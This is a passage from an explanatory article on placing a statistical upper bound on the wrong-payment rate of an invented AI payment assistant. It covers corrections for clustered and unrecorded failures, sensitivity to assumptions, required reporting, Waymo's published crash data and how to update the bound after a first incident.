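| Clustering | 0.0056% | 38 |
| Older versions and undetected failures | 0.0015% | 10 |
| All three | 0.0098% | 66 |

Multiplying 2.5 by 4 by 38 would give 380, almost six times too much. When sessions share conditions, most of them add little information, so losing nine-tenths of them raises the bound less than it would if they were independent. Once the calculation includes clustering, the other two corrections together raise the bound by only about three-quarters.

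The formula relies on several approximations. It assumes that the failure rate varies between groups according to a beta distribution, that failures escape detection independently, and that an effective session behaves like a real one. It also takes the weight, the detection probability and the correlation as known, when each is an estimate or a judgment. The assessor can at least see which of them matters most by changing one at a time:

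| Changed assumption | Bound |
|---|---|
| None of them | 0.0098% |
| Older versions count for nothing | 0.012% |
| d is 0.05 instead of 0.25 | 0.019% |
| r is 0.001 instead of 0.0001 | 0.057% |
| r is 0.00001 instead of 0.0001 | 0.0027% |
| Sessions fall into four independent months | 0.0047% |

The last row assumes 500,000 sessions a month, with the current version in use only in the latest month. Excluding the older versions raises the bound by less than a fifth, so whether to include them is hardly worth a long argument. The correlation matters far more, and it is the assumption that can't be checked from a clean record. An assessor with time for only one more investigation should look for anything that could make many sessions fail together.

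The confidence level matters less. At 50% the corrected bound would be 0.0023%, still 15 times the simple bound at 95%.

### What a report of the bound must state

A reader can't judge the figure of 0.01% without knowing how the assessor reached it. A short statement for the invented assistant might read:

> From August to November 2026, the assistant handled 2 million sessions with no recorded wrong payment, and the current version handled 500,000 of them. With 95% confidence, the current version makes a wrong payment in at most 0.01% of sessions. This bound assumes that the current version's failure rate is at most five times that of earlier versions, that at least a quarter of wrong payments are recorded, and that the within-group correlation is at most 0.0001.

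The full report should also contain:

- the exact definition of a wrong payment, with the date on which the assessor fixed it and any later changes
- the number of sessions by month, version and type of use, including any that the assessor left out
- who chose the confidence level, and when
- the prior, if the bound is a credible bound
- the evidence for each assumption, and the bound under less favourable values
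- failures of earlier versions, even if the current version has none
- the changes that would make the bound invalid, such as a new model, a new payment tool or a new group of customers

Waymo's safety data are a good example of publishing the inputs. Anyone can download its miles by location and a list of crashes with the identifiers of the federal reports, then repeat the calculation. Waymo also explains that it gives crashes per mile instead of miles per crash because the same difference in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Suppose one car goes 1 million miles between crashes and its human benchmark is 750,000, while another goes 500,000 and its benchmark is 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Miles per crash is even less helpful for a clean record,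 because the observed value is infinite.

### Updating after the first incident

When the first incident arrives, the bound rises but the method stays the same. If failures are independent and all recorded, the assessor changes only the number that is divided by n:

| Incidents in the record | 50% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69/n | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 1.68/n | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 2.67/n | 6.30/n |
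| 3 | 3.67/n | 7.75/n |

The first incident raises the 95% bound by 58% but more than doubles the 50% bound. An organisation that chose the 50% level because it gave a lower figure should therefore expect a proportionally larger correction after its first incident. Best estimates can rise by an even larger factor. With a beta prior, the first incident multiplies the posterior mean by (a + 1)/a, which is 2 for the uniform prior, 3 for the Jeffreys prior and 11 for a prior with a = 0.1.

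For the invented assistant, one wrong payment by the current version would raise the corrected bound from 0.0098% to 0.012%, and ten would raise it to about 0.025%. These increases are modest because the calculation already allowed for failures that came in groups and went unrecorded.

The assessor should search for other cases before recalculating. With d at 0.25, one recorded wrong payment suggests about four in total, and the reviewers can use the first to work out what to look for. The assessor adds any cases they find to the count. If they find many more than three others, the estimate of d was too high, and the assessor has to correct the earlier bound too.

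The developer will usually fix the fault and may want to remove the incident from the record. Waymo's return to the freeways is a reason to wait for evidence that the fix works, such as a test that repeats the conditions of the failure. Even then, the fix removes only one cause and may introduce another. The assessor can publish the bound both ways. For this assistant it is 0.012% with the incident and 0.0098% without it, so the developer would gain little by having the incident removed.

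Before deployment, the organisation also needs to set a limit for the bound, above which it will restrict or stop the system. With a limit of 0.02%, the assistant would stay in service after one wrong payment but not after ten. If the organisation waits for an incident before setting the limit, the people choosing it will already know which limit would keep the assistant running.
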